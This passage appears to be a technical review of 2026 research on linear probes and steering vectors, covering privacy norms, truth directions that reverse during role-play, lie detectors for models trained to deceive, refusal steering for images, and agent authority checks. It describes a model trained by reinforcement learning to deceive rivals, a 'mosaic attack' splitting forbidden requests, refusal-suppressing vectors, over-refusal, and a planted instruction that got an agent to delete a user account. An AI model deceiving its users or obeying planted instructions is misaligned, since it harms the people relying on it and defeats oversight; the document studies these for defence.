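Wang and colleagues left out the sender and the subject because they think these don't directly determine whether a flow is proper, but their own opening example suggests otherwise. Steve may tell his friend Nancy a secret about himself, but Nancy may not tell Bob, partly because the secret isn't hers.

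### Steering three factors at once

Wang and colleagues tested whether models follow the norms that the probe detects by putting Llama 3.1 8B in 200 role-play scenarios, half of which called for discretion. In one, Alex has told the model's character about an eating disorder, and a colleague asks why Alex is so often absent. The model disclosed private information in 42.5 per cent of the scenarios. The four models did so in 24 to 39 per cent of 270 scenarios from ConfAIde.

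The researchers call this a "privacy awareness gap", which resembles the gap between detecting harm and refusing. But their probes read activations from prompts that included an explicit question about whether a practice was acceptable, and the role-play prompts included no such question. The models may represent the norm only when asked about it.

The researchers then steered the model by adding a unit vector for each of the three factors at several layers. According to the paper's introduction, leakage fell to 5 per cent, but the detailed results give 0.5 per cent, which matches the reported 98.8 per cent reduction. The table shows leakage for Llama 3.1 8B, with half the steering strength on ConfAIde.

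| Direction added | Researchers' scenarios | ConfAIde |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 24.1% |
| The probe's direction | 21.5% | 47.4% |
| Information type only | 23.0% | 58.5% |
| Recipient only | 18.5% | 62.6% |
| Terms only | 27.5% | 53.3% |
| All three factors | 0.5% | 2.6% |

On ConfAIde, steering along any one factor more than doubled leakage, while steering along all three almost eliminated it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already balances the factors to some extent, and that steering along only one disturbs the balance.

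Another of their experiments casts doubt on this. They repeated the procedure with newly generated examples for all five factors in the theory. This time, steering along information type alone raised leakage on their own scenarios to 50 per cent, whereas before it had lowered leakage to 23 per cent. The effects of recipient and terms also reversed. They blame noise from the two additional directions, but these tests steered along only one direction at a time. The cause could simply be a flipped sign, because a principal component can point either way and a list of recipients doesn't determine which end stands for privacy.

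The combined method is also closer to single-direction steering than it sounds, because the sum of three fixed vectors is itself a fixed vector. If the three are perpendicular and equally long, their sum is about 1.7 times as long as each of them, so the steering is also stronger. This vector reduced leakage more than the probe's direction did, but that doesn't show that privacy requires three separate controls. A fixed vector also can't apply the matching norm by itself, because it moves all four flows by the same amount. Any distinction between the doctor and the bank has to come from later layers.

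The most serious problem is that steering damages the model's other abilities. On 200 instructions unrelated to privacy, the steered model's helpfulness fell from 4.58 out of 5 to 1.04 at half strength. At full strength, its helpfulness, coherence and relevance all received the lowest possible score, so any drop in leaked secrets could simply reflect incoherent output.

The judge, another language model, still rated 90 per cent of the steered answers to the researchers' scenarios as appropriate, which is hard to reconcile with those scores. In the only version of the judge's instructions printed in the paper, disclosure counts as wrong, so the judge may have rated nonsense as appropriate even where sharing was proper. Wang and colleagues consider the drawback manageable and propose tuning the strength for each factor. The benefits also varied by model. On ConfAIde, full-strength steering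 eliminated leakage in Llama 3.1 but raised it from 24 to 43 per cent in Llama 2.

### Why a harm probe misses privacy violations

Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NEUROFILTER*, trained probes to protect AI agents that have access to personal records. They define the norm as a function that assigns 1 or 0 to each combination of personal detail and recipient. For example, an insurance agent may need a customer's policy details but not everything the customer has told a doctor.

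They first tested a general probe for harmful requests, trained on 2,000 jailbreaks and 2,000 benign prompts. In an insurance scenario, it classified at most 65 per cent of requests correctly, whichever layer of GPT-OSS 20B it used. The safety classifier Llama Guard 4 also did poorly, even when it had the privacy rules. It flagged every improper request, but also 76 per cent of the proper ones. These results aren't surprising, because asking for somebody's diagnosis is harmful only in some contexts.

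Probes trained on the insurance scenario itself were close to 100 per cent accurate in nearly all layers, but that probably overstates how well they generalise. The 16,000 examples combined 80 prompts with 200 personal profiles. The researchers only made sure that no combination appeared in both training and testing, so the same prompt could appear in both with different profiles.

Das and Fioretto also trained a separate probe to detect requests for each sensitive detail, then used a weighted sum of these probes to detect privacy violations. In Qwen 2.5 32B, the combined probe was up to 98 per cent accurate. A sum is enough here because the scenario has a fixed list of details that the agent must not reveal. If b never changes in the matching norm, the verdict depends only on a, so a single boundary can represent it, but the same boundary would give the wrong answer every time with the other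 recipient.

The direction for violations in the insurance scenario was nearly perpendicular to the one in a scheduling scenario. The two scenarios involve different information, so some of the difference in direction may reflect their topics. Das and Fioretto recommend training a separate probe for each context. The developer then handles the interaction between information and recipient by choosing the probe, so the network doesn't need to compute it. That works if the developer knows who the recipient is, but not if the model has to infer the recipient from the conversation.

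The conditions for a violation can also be spread over several messages. In a "mosaic attack", someone splits a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions and combines the answers. To detect this, Das and Fioretto measure how the activation changes after each message, project each change onto a learned direction, and add up the results. The changes sum to the total displacement since the start, so the score doesn't depend on the path between the first and latest activations. On a benchmark that covers many kinds of harm besides privacy, the method's accuracy in six models exceeded 80 per cent after three turns and peaked above 90 per cent.

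### When steering vectors add up

Developers may want a model to have several traits at once, such as being brief and discreet. A simple approach is to compute a steering vector for each trait and add them. If two unit vectors have a cosine similarity of c, adding both raises the projection onto each by 1 + c, so they reinforce each other when c is positive and weaken each other when it is negative.

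In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) measured these cosines for different tones at one layer of Llama 3.2 3B. They ranged from −0.45 for concise and expert to 0.46 for casual and empathetic. Adding unit vectors would therefore give each tone 0.55 times the intended push in the first pair and 1.46 times in the second. Unequal lengths also skew the sum toward the longer vector. The longest of their personality-trait vectors was up to 2.8 times as long as the shortest. If two vectors with that length ratio are perpendicular, their sum has a cosine of 0.94 with the longer one and 0.34 with the shorter one.

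In the same model, plain addition raised personality-trait scores by an average of 1.26 points out of 10 when the researchers steered one trait, 0.74 with two and 0.41 with three. Their method raised them by 2.56, 2.27 and 1.83. It constructs a subspace containing the directions for all the traits and checks at each token which traits the activation opposes. It then rotates the part of the activation inside the subspace towards those traits. Unlike a fixed vector, it can leave an activation unchanged if the traits are already present, but it still steers towards the same traits in every context.

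Another possible remedy is to subtract the second vector's component along the first, which makes the two perpendicular. This protects the first trait but weakens the second. If the cosine between the original vectors is −0.45, the push along the first vector rises from 0.55 to 1, but the push along the second falls from 0.55 to 0.35.

In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) compared this remedy with others, using vectors for 36 writing styles such as sarcasm and rhyme. The table gives the results for pairs of styles. "Loss" is how much less strongly the text expressed each style than with steering for that style alone, in points out of 100. Coherence is also scored out of 100.

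| Method | Loss, Qwen 2.5 7B | Coherence, Qwen | Loss, Llama 3.1 8B | Coherence, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the vectors perpendicular | 28.5 | 36.8 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
| Add them at different layers | 26.6 | 40.5 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average the vectors at their tuned strengths | 29.9 | 47.9 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
| Average unit vectors at layer 16 | 40.1 | 97.0 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
| Average unit vectors at layer 20 | 20.1 | 75.9 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

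Every method lost at least 15 points, and those that didn't use unit vectors often produced incoherent text. With four styles at once, most methods failed to express the styles at all in emails and summaries. At least for the unit-vector methods, this is partly because each vector contributes only a quarter of an average of four, and Subbiah and colleagues kept the overall strength fixed. They suggest that the strength should probably increase with the number of styles.

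Addition worked better in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, where Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) added each vector at the layer where it was most effective alone. They tested four models with vectors for the answer's language, for conciseness and for suppressing refusals. The language and refusal vectors were nearly perpendicular, and steering with both beat written instructions on average in every model. Steering for language and conciseness was less reliable and generally did worse than instructions. Those two vectors overlapped slightly in later layers, so they suggest that vectors may need to be perpendicular to combine well.

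A simpler explanation for the difference is that models readily follow an instruction to answer briefly in German, but their safety training makes them resist an instruction not to refuse. Steering was therefore compared with a much weaker baseline in the combination that involved refusal. With only three vectors, it is also hard to separate the effect of the angle from other differences between the traits.

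Adding activation vectors did worst when the requirements were strict. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 8B on pairs of requirements that a program could check, such as answering in Spanish and using 10 to 50 words. Adding the vectors satisfied both requirements in only 1.6 per cent of cases on one set of pairs and 0.5 per cent on another. Answer quality averaged 1.1 out of 5, so the vectors may simply have stopped the model from working properly.

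Radevski and colleagues instead trained an artificial token for each requirement and placed these tokens in the prompt. They then kept them fixed and trained another token to mean "and", using pairs of requirements. With this token, the model satisfied both requirements in 90.9 per cent of cases for pairs of the kind used in training, and in 76.9 per cent when at least one requirement had not been used to train the "and" token. The corresponding figures were 90.7 and 71.8 per cent with written instructions, and 81.3 and 62.1 per cent with the requirement tokens alone.

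One reason may be that the tokens enter at the bottom of the network, so every layer can help work out how the requirements fit together, while a vector added halfway up leaves fewer layers to do this. But "and" is also an easy way to combine requirements, because all of them apply to every answer. A rule that lets medical data go only to a doctor must apply in some conversations but not others. Polytopes and activation floors can switch on and off like this, but a single limit can apply the matching norm only if the network has already computed the product.

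## Directions whose meaning changes with context

Most of the methods described so far fix a direction in advance and apply it to every input, assuming it means the same thing everywhere. Probes can fail on new data, and an activation floor set in English can be in the wrong place for Swahili. A direction can also change meaning within a single conversation, so that answers that were towards the "true" end move to the "false" end.

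### Opposite day

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They assembled yes/no questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", half of which had "Yes" as the correct answer. They gave the model every question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activation while the model processed the answer. This let them measure how the model represents an answer it would never have given. They then trained a linear probe to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, using prompts with no earlier conversation.

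If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, the margin is

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)],

where a⁺ is the correct answer, a⁻ is the incorrect one, and the sum runs over all the questions. If "No" scores 2 for the question about sound and "Yes" scores −3, that question adds 5 to the margin. If the two scores trade places, it subtracts 5. A negative margin means that the probe, on balance, places wrong answers further towards "true" than right ones.

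The researchers then told the model that it was opposite day and it should reverse all its answers. They added two examples, including a reply that all Fortune 500 companies are based in Antarctica. The margin on new questions shrank after the instruction and became negative after the examples. A probe for ethical answers reversed in the same way. Gemma's own accuracy on general questions fell from 99.0 to 11.8 per cent. Both reversals also appeared in Qwen3 14B, though less cleanly.

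Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe had learned which answer the model was supposed to give. Normally that is the true answer, but on opposite day it is the false one. They therefore trained a new probe on both ordinary and opposite-day versions of the questions, always labelling the true answer as correct. This training required a direction that separated true answers from false ones whether or not the model was playing the game.

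### A sturdier direction that still reverses

The researchers tested the new probe on two conversations. One was a published discussion with a chatbot about its own consciousness. In the other, a chatbot describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma had written neither, but the researchers replayed both as if it had. The margin for general science questions stayed positive throughout both conversations, while the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative. The share of Gemma's answers that were correct changed in much the same way.

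| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

People disagree about whether a language model could be conscious, so the first conversation might not have moved the model away from the truth. But the direction also reversed on the chakra questions, which have less ambiguous answers. It reversed again when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself instead of replaying someone else's. The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma, and the 4-billion version showed little change, perhaps because it makes less use of a long conversation.

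Openly fictional stories, which the model supplied when the user asked for science fiction, had much less effect than the conversations did. A story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed the margin, and one about a language model with Gemma's name becoming conscious changed it somewhat more. False or fanciful content in the prompt is therefore not enough to cause the reversal.

The effect of steering can also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues computed another direction, from activations just before the answer, that pushed Gemma towards "Yes" when there was no earlier conversation. After the chakra conversation, adding the same vector pushed Gemma towards "No" on questions about chakras. On the consciousness questions, the vector had a similar effect before and after the conversation. A developer therefore can't test a steering vector only on short prompts and assume that it will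 work the same way late in a long conversation. The experiment doesn't show that the factuality direction controls Gemma's answers, because that direction was computed from a different token.

### Expected answers, roles or changed facts

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how a probe can confuse the truth with the expected answer. In its game, a model learns a secret bit, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Let t be +1 or −1 for the bit, and let r be +1 for an ally and −1 for a rival. The expected answer is then e = tr. With allies, e always equals t, so training a probe to find the truth gives the same result as training it to find the expected answer. With rivals, e is always the opposite of t, so a probe that ranks the expected answers with an AUROC of 0.9 ranks the truth with an AUROC of 0.1.

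Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 2 9B until it deceived rivals every time. The truth could still be read from the last layer's activations in conversations with rivals, where a probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000. A probe trained only on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on the same activations, which on its own might suggest that the model had learned to hide the truth. The probe trained on both kinds of conversation had the advantage of more examples, including labelled deceptive ones.

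Since r is its own inverse, t = er. This is the same product as in the rule about medical and financial data, so no weighted sum of the expected answer and the listener's role can give the truth. The network must either store the truth bit itself or compute the product. In the main game, the prompt states the bit, and the successful probe may be reading a copy of that statement. In a harder version, the model must work out the bit by comparing two quantities. There, a probe on a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals did no better than chance up to layer 16 but reached 1.000 in deeper layers. This means the probe wasn't just reading a copied word.

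This explains opposite day well, but not the later reversals, because Lampinen and colleagues' second probe had to work whichever answer was expected. A person playing opposite day still holds ordinary beliefs, whereas the speaker in the chakra conversation appears to mean what it says. A direction for "what this speaker takes to be true" would therefore reverse on questions about chakras but not during opposite day. It would also not reverse on the question about sound in space, because the speaker has no unusual views about sound.

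Lampinen and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, in which the model represents statements from the standpoint of the role it is playing. Their best evidence is a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one insisting that they are conscious and the other denying it. The direction switched back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. In another test, they added an exchange to the chakra conversation in which the model criticises its own earlier claims. The margin moved substantially back towards its original value, although it didn't become positive. If the conversation had erased what the model knew about chakras, one exchange would have been unlikely to restore so much of it.

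Some kinds of training seem to change how a model represents facts. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical characters such as Darwin. They used a probe to score claims that are now known to be false but that the character would have accepted, such as that an invisible aether carries light. On their scale, 0 is the average score for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. Training the model on answers in character raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05. When challenged, the model defended the claims 14 per cent of the time.

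They compared this with a version of Llama that showed emergent misalignment. In that model, claims that denied or praised historical atrocities moved up by 0.28 on the probe, and the model defended 56 per cent of the false claims in the test. A more intensive form of character training produced a shift between the other two, 0.12, but the models trained this way defended their characters' false beliefs 62 per cent of the time.

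The small shift during role-play seems to conflict with the reversals in Gemma. One difference is that Sturgeon and colleagues mainly probed statements in the user's message, while Lampinen and colleagues probed the model's own answer. When a model plays Darwin, the user's statements aren't necessarily Darwin's opinions. But Sturgeon and colleagues report similar results with the statements in the model's turn, so this can't be the whole explanation. It may also matter that Gemma's conversations already included model turns asserting the odd claims, whereas a character description only specifies whom to play. Running both probes on the same conversations would help separate these possibilities.

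For now, the best explanation of the opposite day result is that the direction tracks the expected answer, and the best explanation of the conversation results is that the model is role-playing. Under either explanation, a developer who wants to catch false statements has the same problem, because a direction that follows the model's current role will mark a falsehood as true exactly when the role calls for it.

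### Instructions and harder tasks

Adding a question to the prompt can change a truth direction, even without a role or a long conversation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, April 2026) compared probes trained on bare statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", with probes trained on the same statements placed after the question "Is the following correct?" In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions were almost perpendicular for simple facts. Different wordings of the question gave similar directions, so the change came mainly from asking for a judgment.

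Ying and colleagues showed that two probes can be useful for the same task even when their cosine similarity is low, so the transfer tests are more informative than cosine similarity. Probes trained on bare statements did much worse at some layers when the prompt asked about a simple fact. The decline was more consistent when the statement required counting, and probes for arithmetic declined less.

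Asking for a judgment also improved transfer between kinds of statement. A probe trained on two-step arithmetic transferred only weakly to simple facts when both were presented as bare statements, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 when the prompts asked whether the statements were correct. The instruction may lead the model to represent the truth of different kinds of statement closer to a single shared direction.

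Negation shows how a direction can reverse between layers. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on statements like the one about Paris had an AUROC of nearly 0 on negated statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". The early layers may only represent whether the city and the country belong together, which matches the truth of a plain statement but is the opposite of the truth of a negated one. Truth is then again a product, here of the match and the negation. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both kinds of statement, so the network had apparently combined the two.

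The probes had more trouble with statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The activations therefore contained the information, but training on the simpler task hadn't found the right direction. Probes trained on two-step arithmetic scored below 0.65 on three-step problems. Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the models could solve these problems, and a model can't represent the truth of a sum it hasn't computed. The harder statements were also longer, which could have affected the probes' scores.

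Applying a norm with several conditions is probably more like counting German cities than recalling where Paris is. A direction that works on obvious cases may therefore be a poor guide to cases that require combining several facts.

### Training on varied contexts

If probes confuse truth with things that usually accompany it, developers can add training examples in which they don't occur together. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tried this with simple facts about cities, translations and chemical elements. They used true and false statements, negated statements, and yes/no questions that the model had been told to answer incorrectly. For these questions, the true answer went against the instruction and was also unlikely.

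They tested their probe and eight earlier ones on models playing 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They defined a lie as a statement that contradicts what the default assistant says, even if the character would believe it. In the first test, true answers followed the ordinary assistant prompt and false ones followed the character prompt, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the prompt. In the second, both answers followed the character prompt. In another test, the true answer disobeyed an instruction and the false one obeyed it. The model had to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choices were "(13)" and "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

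| Training data for the probe | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, negations and forced wrong answers (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| Facts and negations in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Paired truthful and dishonest replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |

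The new probe's training data included true answers that broke instructions, so its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising. Its success with the characters is more impressive, because none of them appeared in its training data. It scored at least 0.900 on both character tests in each of three models, including the Gemma 3 27B that Lampinen and colleagues studied.

Lampinen and colleagues also trained their probe on forced wrong answers, but it reversed. Among other differences, the new probe reads the token that ends the reply, after a full sentence, while theirs reads a one-word answer. Von Klinski and colleagues tested the new probe with only a character description and a single question. They acknowledge that models often drift into such characters over long conversations, which they didn't test. They also expect to find more misleading cues. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?"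 probe scored almost perfectly on all three of their tests for such cues, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

Another response is to train a new probe for each context, but retraining can cause the failures it is meant to fix. Jayabahu wrote 14 variations of the instruction to deceive rivals and retrained a probe on the truthful answers under each one. In Llama 3.1 8B, the retrained probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on deceptive answers, while a fixed probe, trained once under a reference instruction, scored at least 0.875 under every variation. Under one instruction, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986, although both had classified every new truthful answer correctly. But fixed probes aren't always better. In a reward-trained Gemma model, a fixed probe's score fell to 0.282 when the model had to infer the bit, while a retrained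 probe could still read it perfectly.

### Images and re-centring

Many models accept images as well as text. Researchers would like to use a refusal direction computed from text on images too, because unsafe text is easier to collect than unsafe images. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini computed this direction from text in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (June 2026), then gave models safe and unsafe images to caption. In Gemma 3 4B, both kinds of image had large projections onto the refusal direction. The direction also separated safe from unsafe images poorly in two other models.

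The unmodified models still captioned nearly all the safe images, so a projection that accompanies refusal in text doesn't mean the same thing for an image. But steering that amplifies each input's projection will push safe images towards refusal. On the graph paper, if attaching any image added (4, 3) to the activation, the request for a new bank card with an image attached would land on the same point as the pipe-bomb request.

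D'Incà and colleagues estimated this shift by averaging the activations for randomly coloured images, which have no safe or unsafe content. They subtracted the average from each new activation and steered towards refusal only if the remaining projection was positive. The method needs no unsafe images. The table shows how often the models refused with and without it.

| Model | Safe images | Unsafe images |
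|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1% → 1.3% | 18.2% → 43.3% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.1% → 7.3% | 0.2% → 68.1% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 0.5% → 10.3% | 11.2% → 70.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1% → 2.2% | 14.2% → 78.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1% → 0.6% | 22.9% → 51.1% |

Re-centring made a large difference in some models. Without it, Molmo2 refused 99.2 per cent of safe images and InternVL refused 63.9 per cent. The full method barely changed four models' scores on a visual reasoning test, but Qwen3.5's score fell from 50.8 to 38.2 per cent. The paper calls this "modest over-refusal", which understates the damage.

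Subtracting one average works only if images shift activations in roughly the same way, and the effect of images on behaviour varies between models. Zhang, Feng and colleagues attached a blank image to harmful and harmless requests in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (September 2026). The image clearly changed how readily models refused in 17 of 22 model settings, with refusal becoming more likely in 10 and less likely in 7. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) reports a similar split. A harmful image lowered Qwen2.5-VL 7B's refusal rate on harmful text from 90.7 to 76.9 per cent, whereas any image, even a blank one, made Qwen3-VL 2B refuse more often.

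The position of the image also limits where a correction can work. Each token draws only on the tokens before it, so an image placed after a request can't change the request's activations. Zhang, Feng and colleagues found that such an image still changed whether the model refused. A monitor that reads only the request would miss the image's effect.

### Steering by different amounts

Steering can also adapt to the input. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, keep the direction v fixed but calculate the strength from the activation:

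h ← h + (c · h + b)v.

The method learns a separate vector c and number b for each layer. An input that already shows the desired behaviour can get a small push, while another can get a large one or even one in the opposite direction. For example, the method made one field of a structured answer more positive and another more negative.

The researchers tested the method on 11 tasks, learning the strengths from only ten example answers per task. The gain in average accuracy over a fixed strength was largest in Qwen2.5 7B (from 65.1 to 86.5 per cent) and smallest in Llama 3.2 1B (from 51.3 to 58.9 per cent). Averaged over four models, accuracy on school mathematics rose from 42 to 76 per cent. But the method made almost no difference to refusing toxic requests (95.0 per cent with a fixed strength and 94.5 with a varying one), and it was slightly worse than a fixed strength at producing ornate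 vocabulary.

Even random directions steered Qwen2.5 7B with about 72 per cent accuracy when their strength varied, compared with 65.1 per cent for the proper direction at a fixed strength. Much of what the method learns about a task must therefore be in the strengths, so its success is even weaker evidence of what v represents than the success of ordinary steering. The proper directions were still far better than random ones at detecting concepts.

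A varying strength could in principle correct a vector whose effect reverses, as long as the activation reflects the change in context. Hsu and colleagues' tasks don't include conversations like the one about chakras, so this is untested. The formula also can't apply the medical and financial rule in one step if the network represents only the two separate factors. The strength is a weighted sum of those factors, so it can't push both forbidden flows towards refusal without also affecting at least one permitted flow. Steering at several layers can overcome this limitation, because the network does further non-linear computation between them.

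### Facts that never reach the model

Re-centring, varied training and flexible steering all depend on information already in the activations, so they can't help when the model never received the deciding fact, as with the nurse and the poisoner who type the same question. Often the missing fact is whether the sender has the authority to make a request. If a company's assistant receives the message "Delete the account of user 7731" with nothing to identify the sender, the activations are the same whether an administrator or an intruder sent it. Any safety rule based only on the activations must therefore treat both requests the same way.

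If 90 of 100 such messages come from administrators, allowing all of them causes 10 mistakes and refusing all of them causes 90. No rule based on the activations can make fewer than 10 mistakes on average. Random sampling might lead the model to delete the account for one sender and not the other, but the difference would not depend on who was authorised.

In *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (June 2026), Li and Zhao argue that training can't install safe action in an AI agent's weights, because the harm in an action often depends on permission. They accept that a model can learn to avoid harmful text, since that harm is in the text itself. An action a oversteps when the authority it uses, auth(a), isn't contained in the authority the user granted, A. A safe action must also accomplish what the user intended and not be controlled by an instruction an attacker planted. Counting refusals misses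 some violations, such as when an agent tidies one folder with a tool that can change the whole account.

The conclusion depends on inferring that authority isn't in the input because it isn't in the output. A command to delete user 7731 does read the same whoever approved it, but the input often contains information about what is authorised. A system prompt can list an agent's permissions, a request usually implies some limits, and the chat format can mark which text came from the user and which from a web page. With such information, authorised and unauthorised actions can produce different activations, and a probe or a trained model may learn to tell them apart.

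In one of Li and Zhao's examples, a planted instruction asked an agent to demonstrate account deletion by removing user 7731. The original model refused, while a version trained to resist planted instructions carried out 78 per cent of such attacks. This supports their claim that safety training can backfire. But the original model must have refused because of something in its input, which suggests that the input contained a usable warning.

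They also report that models with no special defence training used only the authority they needed in fewer than 15 per cent of requests, partly because broader tools often required less information to use. A model that picks a broader tool for that reason has chosen badly among options it could see. This is good evidence that current models handle authority unreliably, but it doesn't show that they can't learn to do better.

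Their practical proposal doesn't depend on the stronger claim. A separate program would keep a record of what the user has authorised, check each action before it runs, and then allow it, narrow it or refer it to a person. Such a program can look up facts that the model never received. Copying the record into the prompt would help the model choose suitable actions, but anyone can type "I am the administrator", so something outside the model still has to verify that claim.

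Li and Zhao also see the external check as a reason to remove defences from the model itself. Removing them would be risky because, as they acknowledge, specifying the authority for an open-ended task is still an open problem. Permission to send email covers a scam as well as an invitation. A program that checks only permissions would allow both, and telling them apart requires reading the message.
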